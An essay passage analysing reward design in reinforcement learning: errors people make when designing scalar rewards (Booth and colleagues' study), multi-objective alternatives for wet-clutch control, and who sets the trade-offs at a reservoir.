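$$\text{Going to eat: } \; 9(0.3) + 5(1) + 9(-1) = -1.3 \qquad\qquad \text{Staying at the water: } \; 23(0.3) = 6.9$$

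The participant had judged how good each situation was on its own, as 83% of the group did at some point. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 they could assess) overfitted their reward to one algorithm or its settings. This figure is less convincing because they counted anyone who had tried and rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final one on at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward that is good overall could easily lose one of those comparisons. But some of the losses were very large. One participant rejected a reward that led to about 28 meals per run with deep Q-learning and submitted one that led to less than one meal per run.

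### Errors that separate rewards would not prevent

Booth and colleagues' task has only one real objective, and a correct scalar reward was available to everyone. Their results therefore support the claim that solutions can be lost because engineers fail to find a suitable reward, but not the claim that solutions can be lost because no such reward exists.

A vector reward can contain many of the same mistakes as a scalar one. Knox and colleagues consider measuring a car's progress as the fraction of the route it completes. Suppose one car always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both have an expected progress of 0.5, whether that value is added to a sum or kept as a separate entry in a vector. Most passengers would prefer the second car. A reward for arriving would reflect this preference in either format, but it would ignore any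 value in being dropped off elsewhere.

A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both include the damage to the car. Keeping the two penalties separate doesn't prevent someone from counting the damage twice when choosing the weights. Knox and colleagues note that most of their checks also apply to the utility function that a user chooses after multi-objective learning.

Separate measurements could still help a designer notice a mistake. A record of crashes would quickly show what the CARLA reward encourages, but an engineer can keep one while training on a scalar reward. In Booth and colleagues' study, participants could see a graph of how much the agent ate next to a graph of their reward, and more than half still submitted a faulty reward. The environment's layout changed with each new agent they trained, so a reward could seem to work in an easy layout and fail in a hard one.

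Knox and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how well a reward matches the interests of the people affected. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes comparing a person's ranking of possible behaviours with the ranking implied by the reward. This comparison can mislead the designer if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

### The wet clutch

Hayes and colleagues' one real comparison involves a kind of clutch used in tractors and other heavy vehicles. A piston pushes two sets of plates together in oil, which lets the engine's power reach the wheels. The clutch engages smoothly but takes a long time if the piston moves slowly, while moving it fast jerks the vehicle and may damage the machinery.

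In *Improving wet clutch engagement with reinforcement learning*, Van Vaerenbergh, Rodríguez and colleagues (2012) first trained a controller in a simulation of part of the process, then continued training on a real clutch with a different reward, based on the measured loss of torque (turning force). According to Hayes and colleagues, the scalar reward covered speed only implicitly, through discounting. Presumably a smooth engagement was worth less the later it came. The discount factor then determines the balance between speed and smoothness, so changing that balance means changing a setting that can also affect how well the agent learns.

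In *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013) tried several ways of combining the objectives, estimated the Pareto front each could reach and used a simple search to find good settings. Hayes and colleagues report that some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones.

The two studies concern the same type of machine, and Van Vaerenbergh and Ann Nowé worked on both. Nowé also co-wrote the practical guide. But Hayes and colleagues don't say whether the two studies had the same number of attempts, whether both tested their policies on a real clutch, or whether "better" means better on both objectives. Because Brys and colleagues also combined the objectives into one number before each round of training, their result supports trying many scalar rewards rather than stopping at the first acceptable one. It doesn't show an advantage for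 learning from vectors.

In *Multi-Objective X-Armed Bandits*, Van Moffaert, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues kept the objectives separate while searching for signals to control a clutch. On average, their method found 222 signals that were not dominated by any other it had tried, while random search found 7. They did not compare it with a search over weighted sums. They had no reliable model of what happens after the clutch plates touch, so they simulated only the movement before contact and left tests on the real clutch for later.

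On a real machine, each extra reward an engineer tries can also require another long training run. An overview of *learning strategies for wet clutch control* reports that every method it compared could eventually engage the clutch well, but reinforcement learning took so long that it was suitable only for calibration before use.

### Who sets the trade-off at a reservoir

The clutch's speed and smoothness benefit the same vehicle owner, but the objectives at a reservoir belong to different people. Hayes and colleagues describe a lake with gates at its outlet. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water in winter and spring and release it in the growing season. People on the shore want the level to stay within a range that prevents floods and allows recreation. The power company wants to generate electricity, and boats need enough water to navigate.

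Suppose an engineer gives 1 point for each unit of electricity, −2 for each unit of water the farms lack and −1,000 for a flood. An extra 1% chance of a flood lowers the expected reward by 10 points, as much as 5 units of missing water. The agent will accept that risk to the people on the shore whenever it reduces the farms' shortage by more than 5 units. The engineer has decided who should bear the risk, possibly while only trying to get the agent to behave sensibly.

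A multi-objective method would let the operator and representatives of each group compare the trade-offs between several policies. Someone would still have to choose one, and the engineer may still decide what to measure. If nobody measures navigability, the reward vector will not include the boat owners' interest in it.

Someone other than the engineer can decide the trade-offs in a scalar reward. Hayes and colleagues note that designers at wind farms often combine power production and turbine wear in a weighted sum, with weights based on the operators' expertise. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the effects of driving in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so a reward in dollars would subtract $11.60 for each one-in-a-million risk of death. A public authority would then have set this part of the trade-off. People could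 still object to the figure, or to putting a price on life at all, and the authority would not know in advance what behaviour its figure would produce.

Neither the clutch studies nor the reservoir example describes a multi-objective agent in regular operation. Hayes and colleagues list applications in 15 other areas, including traffic management, drug design and education, but they don't separate research projects from systems in everyday use. The list is evidence of wide research interest, but it doesn't show how many organisations rely on these methods.
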